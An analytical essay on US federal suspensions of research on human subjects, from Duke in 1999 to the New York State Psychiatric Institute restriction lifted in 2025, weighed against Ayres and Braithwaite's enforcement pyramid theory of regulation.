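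Duke's failure to remove the two grants officials as voting members is the hardest to excuse. Recruiting and training a new board takes months, but Duke could have removed two voters in an afternoon. Ralph Snyderman, Duke's chancellor for health affairs, reported on February 1 that Duke had removed them. OPRR found that they had voted at three meetings in January and February, the last on the day of his report. Without them the meetings had no quorum, so every decision made there was invalid.

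Carome concluded that the lack of progress "suggests a failure of leadership." Researchers at Duke had a higher opinion of the board, and one called it "nitpicky." These views could both be right, since a board can review each form strictly but still have far too many to handle.

### Four days without new participants

The May 10 order barred Duke from enrolling new participants in federally supported research. Duke extended the halt to studies without federal money, as Hopkins partly did two years later. Patients already receiving experimental treatment could mostly continue under the usual best-interests exception, although the halt is commonly described as having stopped 2,000 studies.

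The suspension mostly hurt people who had not yet joined a trial. At Duke's cancer center, doctors turned away patients who had appointments to start an experimental therapy but had not signed a consent form. "We have patients with desperate needs," Henry Friedman, a professor of pediatrics, told The Cancer Letter, adding that Duke had no treatment outside a trial to offer them. James Jollis, a cardiologist, told the Duke Chronicle (1999) that he had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of therapy. The delay turned out to be short, but patients and doctors did not know that on May 10.

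Duke formed a 12-member task force, which met OPRR in Maryland on Thursday, May 13, and submitted a revised plan that afternoon. OPRR reinstated the assurance the next day, "effective immediately," according to the letter quoted in Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center to Resume Research Studies* (1999). Most of the research could restart, but 274 studies stayed on hold until a review board had reviewed them again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke*. These probably included the studies that Duke had approved at meetings without a quorum, which OPRR had told it to review afresh. OPRR kept a restriction on the assurance that required Duke to train its researchers, set up the second board by June 1 and send quarterly progress reports.

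Carome told the Duke Chronicle that the plan was "very good and required minimal changes." If so, Duke had produced in four days an adequate plan that it had failed to write in almost five months. It had also brought the second board forward from late summer to June. This suggests that Duke had lacked urgency since December, which Snyderman partly conceded when he said, "we should have done it faster."

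People disagreed about whether OPRR had to stop everything to create that urgency. Bert Spilker, who spoke for the drug industry's trade association, thought the office could have settled the dispute without a suspension. Ellis blamed Duke's "enduring unresponsiveness." Redford Williams, a Duke psychiatry professor who had to turn away a volunteer, thought Duke should have been quicker, but also that OPRR could have said, "You have to do this now-or else." His criticism of OPRR is reasonable. The office had warned Duke twice and had already restricted its assurance, but its letters, as The Cancer Letter describes them, did not name a date after which it would stop all enrollment. As at Hopkins, a deadline might have spared patients the wait.

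### Other suspensions between 1998 and 2001

OPRR had taken similar action against Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's Medical Center in Chicago the fall before it suspended research at Duke, although the student newspaper called Duke the first major academic research institution to receive such a suspension. Black reports in *Research and Human Subjects* that OHRP listed Duke, Rush, the University of Illinois at Chicago, Virginia Commonwealth University and the University of Alabama at Birmingham as institutions that OPRR had temporarily barred from research on people.

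The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Meeting of the Board of Trustees* (1999), a set of minutes, confirms the suspension at the university's Chicago campus and mentions the one at Rush. Virginia Commonwealth described its own suspension in VCU News' *VCU officials work around the clock to reinstate research*. OHRP, which had by then replaced OPRR, suspended research at the University of Oklahoma's medical college in Tulsa, according to an Associated Press report in News On 6's *University research suspended after government raises patient concerns* (2000).

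| Institution | Date | What led to the stop | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Presbyterian | Fall 1998 | Charges by OPRR, details not given | Research on people | Lifted soon afterward |
| Friends Research Institute | February 1999 | Not given | Partial: new drug addiction research at several clinics near Los Angeles | Not given |
| Illinois at Chicago | Late August 1999 | An internal whistleblower, then a site visit | All federally funded research on people, with exceptions for data analysis and some treatment | Until a board had reviewed each study anew |
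| Virginia Commonwealth | January 11, 2000 | Faults in the university's reports to OPRR | Enrollment in about 1,500 studies, however funded | Suspension to January 31, restrictions to December 15, 2000 |
| Alabama at Birmingham | Not given | Not given | Not given | Temporary |
| Oklahoma at Tulsa | June 29, 2000 | Safety concerns about one cancer vaccine trial | All government-funded trials on the Tulsa campus | Not given |

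At Virginia Commonwealth, as at Hopkins, much research remained halted after the suspension ended. OPRR reinstated the assurance after 20 days, but VCU News' *OPRR approves VCU's revised MPA* (2000) explains that no study could enroll new patients until Western IRB, an independent review board in Washington State, reapproved it. VCU News' *OHRP lifts restrictions on human subjects research at VCU* (2000) reports that about 100 studies were still in the queue when OHRP lifted the last restrictions in December, which means that researchers near the end of the queue lost most of a year.

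Sources differ on the number of such suspensions, mainly because they count different things. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted seven institutions that OPRR had required to suspend "some or all" of their federally funded research between June 1998 and early 2000. Five are probably Duke, Rush, West Los Angeles, Illinois and Virginia Commonwealth. Alabama is a likely sixth. The seventh could be the Friends institute, whose suspension was partial, or the University of Colorado, which people sometimes list with these cases but does not appear in Black's account.

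The Institute of Medicine wrote in 2001 of "nearly a dozen" academic institutions. Its figure includes assurances that regulators had restricted but not suspended, and it also covers OHRP's first months, after the Inspector General had finished counting. The same passage mentions seven other centers where research stopped within a year of Duke. These are a different seven, because they include centers where the FDA acted and leave out Duke and any center stopped earlier.

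Suspensions were rare by any of these counts. OPRR visited ten institutions and examined the documents of more than 140 others during the period covered by the Inspector General's count of seven suspensions, so it suspended research at about one in twenty of the institutions it investigated. It had also begun to investigate more closely, having made only one site visit in the 14 months before June 1998, so the cluster of suspensions around 1999 is poor evidence that review boards had suddenly become worse.

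### Whether regulators should punish poor records

Duke and Virginia Commonwealth both called their problems administrative, which implies that their boards had protected people properly but failed to document it. That may be true in some cases. For example, OPRR faulted Virginia Commonwealth partly for being slow to report changes in its board's membership, which seems unlikely to hurt a patient.

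Other gaps in the records are more serious because the missing document would be the only evidence that something was done. Virginia Commonwealth's minutes from before September 1999 did not document the required continuing review of any study. The board may have done the reviews without recording them, or it may not have done them at all, and a regulator who visits for two days or reads the files in Washington cannot tell which. It is fair to make the institution prove that it reviewed the research, because it promised to do so in its assurance and can keep minutes far more easily than a federal office can reconstruct what a committee did two years ago.

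The University of Illinois at Chicago had worse gaps in its procedures. President James Stukel told the trustees that federal officials had found that consent forms were missing and some projects had never gone before the review board, and that senior people on campus had known and done nothing. A missing form could mean that it had been lost or that the patient had never agreed to the experiment. Lynda Brodsky, who directed the campus office responsible for protecting research participants, had complained about the problems before contacting federal regulators. An external consultant also warned that research could still take place without the review board's approval, and the trustees concluded that the campus had done little in response.

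Stukel said there was no evidence that the research had harmed anyone, and Duke and Virginia Commonwealth made similar statements. These statements may all be true, but an institution with weak review hears of few injuries even when there are many, a problem that also applies to Hopkins' defense of its safety record.

Tulsa is the best example of poor paperwork being a sign of more serious problems. Researchers on a melanoma vaccine trial complained of incomplete records, and the university hired consultants to investigate. The consultants found faults in how the vaccine was made and in how the team monitored patients. The university stopped the trial in March 2000, but the review board never received the consultants' findings, and researchers falsely told patients that the vaccine had run out. Of the 96 patients, 26 died. They had been seriously ill with cancer, and the president of the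 Tulsa campus, Ken Lackey, said that nothing in the consultants' report or OHRP's letter indicated that the vaccine had killed them.

One such case does not show that missing records usually conceal danger. Tulsa is memorable because the consultants found danger, while searches that find only untidy files seldom get into the newspapers. The re-reviews that followed the suspensions could have supplied better evidence if the universities had reported how many studies the boards changed or rejected. The figures from Virginia Commonwealth are suggestive at most. The university had about 1,500 approved studies in January 2000. By December it had approved about 1,100, some of them new, and about 100 more were waiting, so at least 300 of the old studies were neither reapproved nor waiting. Some of these may have been unsafe, but others had surely finished, and some had never needed board review.

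A stronger argument against these sanctions is that some of the rules did little for participants even when institutions obeyed them. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which had urged OPRR to inspect more, also complained that boards gave too much attention to duties "of questionable protective value." The requirements it wanted to relax included a complete review of every federal grant application before the funding decision. Duke had failed to meet this requirement, and OPRR demanded in December 1998 that it do so, but by the spring of 2000 NIH was preparing to drop the rule.

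Punishing the breach of such rules can even make participants less safe. Board members have limited time, and many served without pay. If a university fears that an incomplete file could get its laboratories closed, its board will spend more of each meeting on files and less on the one trial that might injure someone. Inspectors may not notice, since they can check a file more easily than they can judge a discussion. The Inspector General warned that more enforcement would fall well short of its potential unless inspectors also looked at performance, such as how researchers actually approach people about joining a study.

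But the same office wrote that OPRR's letters to institutions with weak systems cited broad deficiencies with "direct consequences on the rights and safety of research subjects." In one case, a board had not reviewed a study's recruitment procedures, including a document on how to persuade reluctant people to enroll. Some people filed a complaint because researchers contacted them so many times after they had refused. No one was physically injured, so an inspection that looked only for injuries would have missed the problem.

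The problems with Duke's grant applications were a weak reason to stop research. The missing quorums, the votes by grants officials and the forms about DNA were much better reasons, because they affected who decided on the risks and what participants agreed to. But OPRR would have had trouble justifying a total halt in December 1998 on those grounds alone, and it did not try to. By May it could add that Duke had known about most of these problems for months and had corrected few of them.

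A narrower order might have been fairer to the patients. On May 14, OPRR left 274 studies on hold and released the rest, so it could perhaps have stopped only the doubtful studies on May 10. But it had already tried a limited stop in December, when Duke had to suspend 11 projects. Although this was a serious problem for the research teams, it apparently seemed minor to the medical center's leaders, who did not give the review system their full attention until May.

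## Why a severe sanction can work though it is rarely used

Duke wrote an adequate plan only after OPRR had stopped enrollment, despite months of milder pressure. If its leaders had believed in December 1998 that a general stop would follow, they might have acted then and made the stop unnecessary. According to a well-known theory of regulation, a severe sanction mostly influences behavior in this way, while the regulator holds it in reserve.

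### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to settle an old dispute over whether companies obey the law only under threat or can be gently persuaded to comply. They proposed that a regulator arrange its measures in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most regulatory action takes place. If it fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts a plant or suspends a license, and at the top revokes the license permanently. The pyramid narrows because the regulator uses each measure less often than the one below it. The regulator moves up only when its target refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the target reforms. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on how the public reacts to such enforcement, calls this arguably the most influential model of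 its kind in recent years.

The rule for escalating sanctions comes from game theory. John Scholz modeled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do better if both cooperate. The regulator can be lenient or harsh, and the firm can comply or evade. Scholz argued that the regulator usually does best with tit-for-tat, which means staying lenient until the firm evades, punishing it at once, and returning to leniency as soon as it complies again. An evader can then exploit the regulator's leniency only once, and a firm that always complies is never punished.

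Ayres and Braithwaite reached the same rule from a less cynical view of business. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in several industries, including nursing homes, and found that the same manager could care about profit one day and about doing right another. Managers who are thinking about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But if the regulator starts with threats, it insults those who meant to comply, and they resist. Under the pyramid, the regulator does not have to guess a manager's motives in advance.

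The threat of a severe sanction makes persuasion more effective. A calculating manager may drag out negotiations to postpone the cost of compliance and perhaps win concessions, but this stops being worthwhile if each delay brings a heavier penalty. Managers who are more willing to comply want to know that cheats will be punished. Chester Bowles, who worked in the federal office that controlled prices during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. His figures are an official's impression, but it is plausible that a large group of firms falls in the middle.

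The threat can also deter people who never weigh the risk. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who thinks of a way to cheat, pictures trouble with the tax office, and drops the idea without working out the odds. He then remembers that he is honest. If an auditor had started by accusing him, he would have thought only about winning. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the regulator to keep punishment in the background for as long as it can.

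They predict that the more severe a regulator's top sanction is, the more it can rely on persuasion. They call an agency that does this a "benign big gun." The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. But Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, conceded that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals. An agency's record of punishments would look the same whether it left its greatest power unused because everyone behaved or because it was timid or too friendly with the industry.

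OPRR and OHRP had their own rough enforcement pyramid, which rose from letters through progress reports and partial halts to suspension of the assurance. Suspension corresponds to the temporary loss of a license in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, one step below the top, because the institution can get its assurance back. The federal offices had no equivalent of the fines and prosecutions in the middle of that pyramid.

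### Four premises and the objections to them

The case for holding an institution-wide stop in reserve rests on four premises:

1. The regulator can detect that an institution is failing.
2. It can increase the pressure step by step.
3. It will use the top sanction if the lesser steps fail, and institutions believe this.
4. An institution can recover by reforming.

If all four are true, an institution is better off repairing its review system early than waiting, and the regulator rarely has to stop research.

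Detection is the weakest of these for research on people. Greg Koski, the director of OHRP, acknowledged in 2001 that its fewer than 50 staff could not regulate some 5,000 review boards (*Human Research Oversight Expands*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2001). OHRP's months of correspondence with Hopkins had not uncovered the failings of the boards there. Ayres and Braithwaite's partial answer is that friendly inspectors get tips. Braithwaite had often seen a mine's safety director take an inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix. A whistleblower played a similar part at the University of Illinois at Chicago. But an informant has to recognize the fault first, and the Hopkins board members, who in OHRP's view did not know the federal rules well, may not have known there was anything to report.

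Many regulators cannot escalate step by step because they have few sanctions between a warning letter and a penalty with catastrophic effects. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. It cannot do that over an ordinary offense, so the station can ignore its warnings. They compare such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons and no army. For research, Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to fill part of this gap by letting the FDA and NIH fine researchers who broke the rules, as an alternative to shutting down research. Applied Clinical Trials reported that universities and companies were wary of added penalties. Fines on individual researchers would also have put little pressure on a university to hire more staff for its boards.

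The federal offices did not always use the milder measures available to them. At Hopkins, OHRP went from written advice to a full suspension without first trying a partial one. In West Los Angeles, OPRR made the opposite mistake and did not penalize a year of missing reports until March 1999. A hospital that can skip a year of reports without consequence has good reason to think it won't be penalized soon.

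Critics of the third premise say that a sanction too severe to use deters nobody. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that this is a danger and cite a parallel from criminal law, in which juries will not convict someone of rape if they think the death penalty for it is excessive. Stopping a hospital's research can hurt sick people who have done nothing wrong, and large hospitals have powerful supporters, such as the two senators who intervened for Hopkins. If hospitals know that officials tend to back down, the threat of suspension will do little to deter them.

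Suspending an assurance is less drastic than it sounds, because enrolled patients can usually continue in their trials and the regulator can lift the order within days. This and the series of suspensions between 1998 and 2001 make the threat more credible. According to Applied Clinical Trials, OHRP suspended research at Hopkins partly to show that it would not tolerate lax oversight by even the most eminent institution. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a similar approach. They think an agency might get years of compliance from one famous case in which it forced a powerful company to submit, provided that it had escalated patiently and given plenty of warning. OHRP gave Hopkins much less warning.

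An agency can even secure compliance through reputation alone for a while. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found that the fines they could obtain were tiny, so they hinted at the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as if compliance were inevitable. This works until a company tests the threat or an official reveals how weak it is. In 1987 the chairman of Australia's broadcasting tribunal publicly complained that gaps in the law had made his agency "a toothless tiger." Reputations presumably also fade with time, since a dean who took office in 2015 may never have heard of the suspension at Duke.

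The fourth premise is that the institution can recover after the sanction. If it can't, it has a strong reason to hide its faults beforehand and no reason to cooperate once the suspension begins. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an idea from the economist Dilip Abreu, who studied how cartels discipline their members. The punishment has a short painful period followed by a longer, more comfortable one, and the offender helps to carry it out because that brings the comfortable period sooner. Duke and Hopkins did most of the work of their own punishment, writing the plans and reviewing the old studies again, while a small federal office checked the results. Without this work by the institutions, OHRP would hardly have had the resources to suspend anyone.

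But a regulator that lifts a suspension quickly may reward an institution that only appears to have reformed, as the hasty re-reviews at Hopkins suggest. An institution's research also does not always recover fully. The University of Pennsylvania, for example, planned to abandon gene therapy trials after the FDA's hold.

Other critics object to the bargaining itself. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, summarizes Steve Tombs and David Whyte's argument that negotiated enforcement tends to hide the conflict between what a business wants and what the public needs. A regulator that depends on cooperation may settle for too little. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give public interest groups a place in the negotiations. The objection has some force in Duke's case, because the dispute ended after a meeting between OPRR and a university task force, although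 OPRR had already rejected several of Duke's offers.

The direct evidence for the theory is modest. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* reports that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and concludes that a harsher last resort does not always make persuasion work better. Armed struggle is very different from closing a laboratory, so this finding counts against the theory as a general law more than against its use on hospitals. In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, Braithwaite (2018) himself calls the evidence that deterrence reduces crime "thin." He still supports some use of deterrence, mainly because it can push offenders into measures that work better than punishment. A suspension could help in the same way if it makes a university accept the second review board it had been putting off.

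### What other institutions did after the suspensions

If the theory is right, a suspension should change conduct at institutions that were never punished but saw another punished. The HHS Office of Inspector General called this a sentinel effect in April 2000 and credited OPRR's suspensions with the strongest effect of this kind.

OPRR had become more active. Besides suspending research at seven institutions, it made ten site visits in 22 months, up from one in the previous 14, or about six times as many per month. To judge how institutions responded, the HHS Office of Inspector General relied mostly on signs of attention. *Science* wrote that OPRR had put every federally funded research institution "on notice." Attendance at the main annual conference on research ethics rose from about 900 to 1,300, and the director of research affairs at Rush, one of the suspended hospitals, gave a talk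 there on the top ten compliance problems and how to avoid them.

There are a few reports of institutions acting in response to a suspension elsewhere. In June 1999 the Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around U.S.* reported that Stanford's medical school had reviewed its record-keeping after Duke's suspension. Glen Gaulton, a vice dean at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, said the suspension "forced everyone to take a look at the way we are doing things," though he was confident that Penn protected its patients properly. That September, Jesse Gelsinger died in a Penn gene therapy trial, and FDA inspectors then found serious faults in how the university's institute had monitored the trial. Penn's review after the Duke suspension may have improved other things, but it did not prevent these problems.

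Emory University in Atlanta made a more definite change after the suspension at Duke, hiring an outside consultant and going from two review committees to four, each meeting monthly, according to *Human-subject research is well-scrutinized* (Rangus, 2001), an article in the university's own newspaper. Two years later, after the suspension at Hopkins, Emory concluded that it had nothing to change. That may have been right, since it had already expanded its review, but the committees still had a heavy load. Emory had 2,058 active studies, and four committees meeting monthly hold 48 meetings a year. If every study had needed its yearly re-review at a meeting, each meeting would have had to cover about 43 of them in addition to any new proposals, though some would have qualified for expedited review.

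Hopkins is the hardest case to reconcile with the sentinel effect. Its researchers and administrators had seen Duke, Illinois and Virginia Commonwealth lose their assurances, yet its review boards were still not discussing most protocols in July 2001. If seven suspensions elsewhere did not fix this at a university with so much to lose, similar faults probably remained at other institutions.

It is also hard to say how much the suspensions contributed to the changes that did occur. The HHS Office of Inspector General said it could not determine precisely how fully the research community had responded. In the same period, the FDA's routine inspections of review boards rose from 213 in fiscal year 1997 to 336 in 1999, Congress held hearings, and Gelsinger's death was in the news. Kathy McClelland, who directed research compliance at Stanford, told the Duke Chronicle that clinical trials were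 attracting more interest anyway because they were becoming more successful. An institution that added a committee in 1999 could have been reacting to any of these.

The few examples come from institutions willing to talk to a reporter about their improvements. Nobody seems to have compared a full set of unpunished institutions before and after Duke's suspension, or checked whether their boards rejected more bad studies. The reports support the modest conclusion that the suspensions frightened administrators across the country and led some to look at their own procedures.

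### An illustrative calculation

An example with illustrative figures suggests how large the threat is in money. Suppose a hospital spends $277 million a year on research on people, spread evenly over the year, and has a 1% chance each year of a stop that halts all of it. That chance is close to the rate in OPRR's busiest period, when it suspended research at seven institutions in 22 months and had about 430 multiple project assurances on file, or roughly 0.9% a year. The example compares a stop of four days, as at Duke, with one of 567 days, as long as a recent restriction on the New York State Psychiatric Institute.

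| Length of the stop | Research held up if it happens | Expected amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | About $3 million | About $30,000 |
| 567 days | About $430 million | About $4.3 million |

A hospital that cared only about these sums would pay at most $30,000 a year to remove the risk of a four-day stop, probably too little to employ one full-time administrator. It would pay less if better review only halved the risk. It could justify paying for a whole department to avoid the longer stop. More frequent enforcement would not make up the difference, because even a four-day stop every year would hold up only $3 million annually.

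However, nobody knows on the first day how long a stop will last. If nine stops in ten lasted four days and the tenth lasted 567, the average would be about 60 days and the expected amount about $460,000 a year, nearly all of it from the rare long stop. A regulator that always reinstated institutions within a week would lose most of this deterrent, a drawback of the quick forgiveness that tit-for-tat requires.

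The calculation overstates the damage from delays by treating delayed research as lost, although much of it can resume later. But it leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the money. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large companies that had been through scandals and found that they worried little about lost profits but cared deeply about the company's reputation and their own. University leaders probably care about reputation at least as much, which would help explain why Emory doubled the number of its committees after a four-day suspension at another university.

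The calculation also leaves out harm to patients, which can weaken deterrence. A hospital that cares about its patients has another reason to avoid a suspension. But the patients who lose access to a trial have no control over the hospital's review board, and the more of them a suspension would hurt, the harder it is for a regulator to order one. A hospital with many desperately ill patients may therefore feel safer from suspension, despite its riskier research, than one that mostly runs surveys.

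## The New York State Psychiatric Institute and a regulator with few staff

Federal regulators have seldom stopped a whole institution's research on people since the suspensions around 2000. The best-documented recent case is the New York State Psychiatric Institute, which belongs to the state's mental health office and shares buildings and staff with Columbia University. As at Hopkins, a participant's death led to the investigation. But OHRP took nearly two years to restrict the institute's assurance and then kept it restricted for 567 days, whereas the suspensions lasted four days at Duke and three at Hopkins.

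### The depression trial

Bret Rutherford, a Columbia psychiatrist, led a trial of levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, in people aged 59 or older with depression and slowed thinking or walking. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of NIH, funded it. According to OHRP's *June 23, 2023* (2023), the letter that imposed the restriction, participants would receive either levodopa or a placebo, and people taking medication for depression could not join.

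One participant was taking antidepressants and a mood stabilizer when signing the consent form. The researchers enrolled this person anyway, gradually withdrew the antidepressants, and waited three weeks for the drugs to clear the body. The review board had not approved this procedure, and the consent form did not mention its risks. The participant then received the placebo and died by suicide. The board learned of the death on July 26, 2021.

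Stopping antidepressants can raise the risk of suicide, according to The Transmitter's *FDA describes ‘objectionable conditions’ at New York State Psychiatric Institute*. Nobody can know whether the participant would have lived if the team had followed the protocol. But the participant had agreed to the trial without a written warning about the withdrawal, and the board had never judged whether the risk was acceptable.

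Rutherford told NIMH that withdrawing medication was standard in all his clinic's studies and that the team had "inadvertently omitted" it from the protocol summary. He had discussed the withdrawal in his grant application, so the funder had a description of a procedure that the review board had not approved. In 1998 OPRR had insisted that Duke's board see whole grant applications. In New York, comparing the application with the protocol summary would have exposed the missing step.

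The team also had trouble finding enough suitable people. The Transmitter's *Shake-up at top psychiatric institute following suicide in clinical trial* quotes Emily Roberts, who managed the trial in its first year, as saying that in such a study "you're going to stretch the boundaries of who is eligible." FDA inspectors later identified nine participants whose withdrawal from medication had not followed the approved plans. Rutherford acknowledged "insufficient oversight of the study protocols" but argued that the drug-free period was mainly meant to protect the data. The FDA replied that the period also protected participants.

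### From one trial to the whole institute

The review board stopped enrollment in the trial on August 11, 2021, and the institute reported the suicide to OHRP on August 23. Its report did not mention the withdrawal of medication. NIMH staff noticed the omission when they read the protocol and consent form, and raised it with OHRP on October 26. Two days later, OHRP announced a joint site visit. By then it had had the institute's report for two months, and it wrote in its letter that it began the investigation in response to NIMH's concerns.

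The visit lasted from November 29 to December 3. A researcher who had enrolled people in the trial did not know that the consent form left out the risks of withdrawal. The board's director was doing work that two directors had once shared, and the board had fewer analysts than before. The officials responsible for the system knew too little about its workload to judge whether it had enough staff.

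OHRP also found that, in another depression study, the board had told the investigator to add the withdrawal of medication to both the protocol and the consent form. He added it only to the protocol. The board missed the omission and approved the form, both then and at several later reviews.

NIMH's auditors examined 45 of the levodopa trial's 46 enrollment files, all that were available, and could not confirm the eligibility of 41 of those participants, about nine in ten. This does not prove that the team should have excluded all 41, since an eligible participant's records can be missing.

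The problems at the institute extended beyond Rutherford, who no longer worked there by June 2023. OHRP had widened its investigation to all HHS-funded studies in December 2021, and the institute's own audits kept finding breaches. Reports from 2022 and 2023, several of which OHRP received in May 2023, concerned four different investigators. They had enrolled people who were ineligible or whose eligibility nobody could confirm, or had failed to carry out safeguards that the board required. OHRP wrote that these breaches raised the concern that the institute's "overall culture" did not promote compliance.

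At Hopkins, the boards had failed to discuss most of the studies they approved. The New York board had weaknesses too, but the greater danger there was that researchers departed from the protocols it had approved. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, told The Transmitter that a basic flaw in trial oversight is that boards review protocols but do not check that investigators follow them.

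The FDA inspected the board separately in early 2023. *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024), the FDA's warning letter, faulted the board for not reporting the suicide to the agency, which the board had left to the investigator. The board had also reviewed ten protocols at a 2019 meeting after its only nonscientist had left. To prevent a repeat, it proposed printing nonscientists' names in bold on its roster, but the FDA wanted a fuller plan. The FDA sent the letter more than a year after the inspection, when OHRP had already stopped the institute's research.

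### What the institute changed before the restriction

The order of events matters for judging what the restriction achieved, because the institute had begun to reform well before OHRP imposed it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | OHRP and NIMH finish their site visit |
| April 2022 | NIH requires an outside audit of all the research it funds at the institute |
| Between the visit and June 2023 | The institute creates a compliance office with three full-time staff |
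| June 12, 2023 | The institute pauses all its research on people |
| June 23, 2023 | OHRP restricts the assurance |
| October 15, 2024 | OHRP sets out its conditions for lifting the restriction |
| January 10, 2025 | OHRP removes the restriction |
| April 17, 2025 | OHRP closes the case |

The institute called its new unit the Office of Research Compliance and Integrity. It also wrote a policy on withdrawing medication, told researchers to prepare quality plans for their studies, and created a director's post for the whole protection program. The chief medical officer of the state's mental health office took over formal responsibility for the assurance. The investigation and the audit that NIH demanded probably caused these changes, but the restriction cannot have caused any of them.

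These reforms also helped bring about the restriction. The institute's monitoring and the outside audits produced many of the reports that OHRP cited as grounds for stopping the research. The institute would have had less to report if it had monitored its studies less closely, which gives other institutions an uncomfortable incentive to do the same. But hiding the breaches would have left participants in studies that nobody was running properly.

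The institute's pause on June 12 was voluntary and came eleven days before the restriction. By then the institute had been under investigation for a year and a half, and on June 7 it had sent OHRP and NIH a draft safety plan in which it admitted "significant deficiencies" in how it protected participants. Its leaders may well have expected an order and decided to act first.

The pause covered all research on people at the institute, whoever funded it, while OHRP's restriction applied only to studies supported by HHS. OHRP therefore stopped no research that the institute had not already stopped, but the institute could no longer decide by itself when to restart its HHS-supported work. NIH soon suspended all its grants for research on people there, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which republished the opening of an investigation by the health news site STAT. Because the two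 agencies acted at nearly the same time, it is impossible to say how much of what followed was due to the restriction.

### The terms for restarting

The usual best-interests exception applied to people already enrolled. To have the restriction loosened or lifted, the institute had to complete eight tasks that OHRP set in its letter of June 2023:

- list every HHS-supported study that the restriction affected
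- explain in writing why any participants should continue
- describe how it would meet the medical needs of people whose studies had stopped
- plan how to tell participants what had happened and why
- say whether it had considered telling people that it had enrolled them improperly
- propose a process, with some outside review, for checking and restarting studies
- inform every other federal department that supported its research
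- commission an outside assessment of its whole system for protecting participants

Through the fourth task, OHRP wanted even participants who stayed in a study to learn that the institute had judged staying to be best for them, so that they could leave if they disagreed. The letter also required progress reports every six months.

OHRP wrote again on October 15, 2024, with its conditions for lifting the restriction, and met with the institute on November 4. It removed the restriction in a letter dated January 10, 2025, which HHS has published. Some accounts, including one by Puresource News, incorrectly say that the ban ended in October 2024.

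By then the institute had agreed to send its studies to outside review boards while it rebuilt its own. The institute's board could resume oversight only after an outside compliance firm confirmed to OHRP that board members and staff had completed their training, that the members knew the federal rules, and that the institute was following its new procedures.

The institute also agreed to have every study checked at four points. Before a study enrolls anyone, the institute's quality staff, with help from Advarra Consulting, visit the researchers to see whether their plans match the approved protocol. An outside governance board must approve the resulting report before recruitment begins. Monitors return after the first participant enrolls, after the third, and six months after the first. They look particularly at consent and eligibility. If the outside compliance firm has concerns about any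 of these later visits, the investigator must stop enrolling people immediately.

This is a sensible response to what went wrong. Auditors could confirm eligibility in only four of the levodopa trial's 45 files, so a check of the first three would very probably have exposed the problem. But the institute hires the outside firms, and a firm that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient. The same difficulty arises when an institution sets up its own review board.

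OHRP closed the case on April 17, 2025. In its closing letter, published by HHS, it noted that the institute's board had resumed oversight after further training. OHRP expected monthly reports until at least December 2026 and intended, "[r]esources permitting," to visit again to check the reforms.

### Whether the longer stop did more good

The official lengths of the suspensions make New York look more different from the earlier cases than it was. Hundreds of studies at Duke stayed on hold after its four-day suspension, and some at Hopkins probably waited for most of a year. In New York, too, only studies that had passed their first inspection could recruit on January 10. But much of the research at Duke and Hopkins restarted within days, while the restriction in New York lasted more than a year and a half.

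Part of the reason is the kind of fault involved. Duke could promise a second board and remove two officials from the first in a few days, and OPRR could judge the plan by reading it. OHRP could have learned much less from a written plan about whether researchers in New York would follow their protocols. The institute had to find outside monitors, train its staff and move its studies to other boards, which takes months. The extra time also let the institute avoid the rush at Hopkins, where boards approved studies carelessly in the week after the suspension.

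The New York reforms go deeper than Duke's. Duke mainly added people and meetings to the system that approves research, while the institute also arranged for outsiders to watch how researchers treat the first few participants. But this does not show that the institute needed 567 days to make its reforms. OHRP took 480 days to set out its conditions for lifting the restriction, then lifted it 87 days later. The institute used the 480 days to work on the tasks from the first letter, but if OHRP could have stated its final conditions in the spring of 2024, the institute might have restarted months earlier with the same safeguards.

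OHRP had little capacity to go faster. Lisa Buchanan, who then directed its compliance division, told STAT that the New York case took up "probably 60-70% of our time." Some of the harm from the delay fell on patients who might have joined a trial and on researchers with sound studies. OHRP could reduce such harm by letting studies resume in stages, as it did at Hopkins.

The New York case is incomplete evidence that a longer halt to research protects participants better. Judging this would require the monitors' findings since 2025, especially how often researchers still enroll people who do not qualify. OHRP's closing letter lists new procedures, consultants and senior staff but gives no such figures.

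### Fewer investigations since 2001

The exact number of assurances OHRP has suspended or restricted since 2001 is hard to determine because the office posts its determination letters individually and publishes statistics on complaints, incident reports and open cases, but not on sanctions. STAT reported that measures as severe as those in New York are rare.

A suspension normally follows an investigation, so the number of investigations gives some idea of how rare suspensions are. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017), OHRP conducted 60 evaluations in response to allegations in 2000, but an average of only five a year from 2011 to 2015. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, calculated from the same data that OHRP opened an evaluation for 195 of 487 allegations (40%) from 2000 to 2003, but for only 22 of 456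 (about 5%) from 2012 to 2015.

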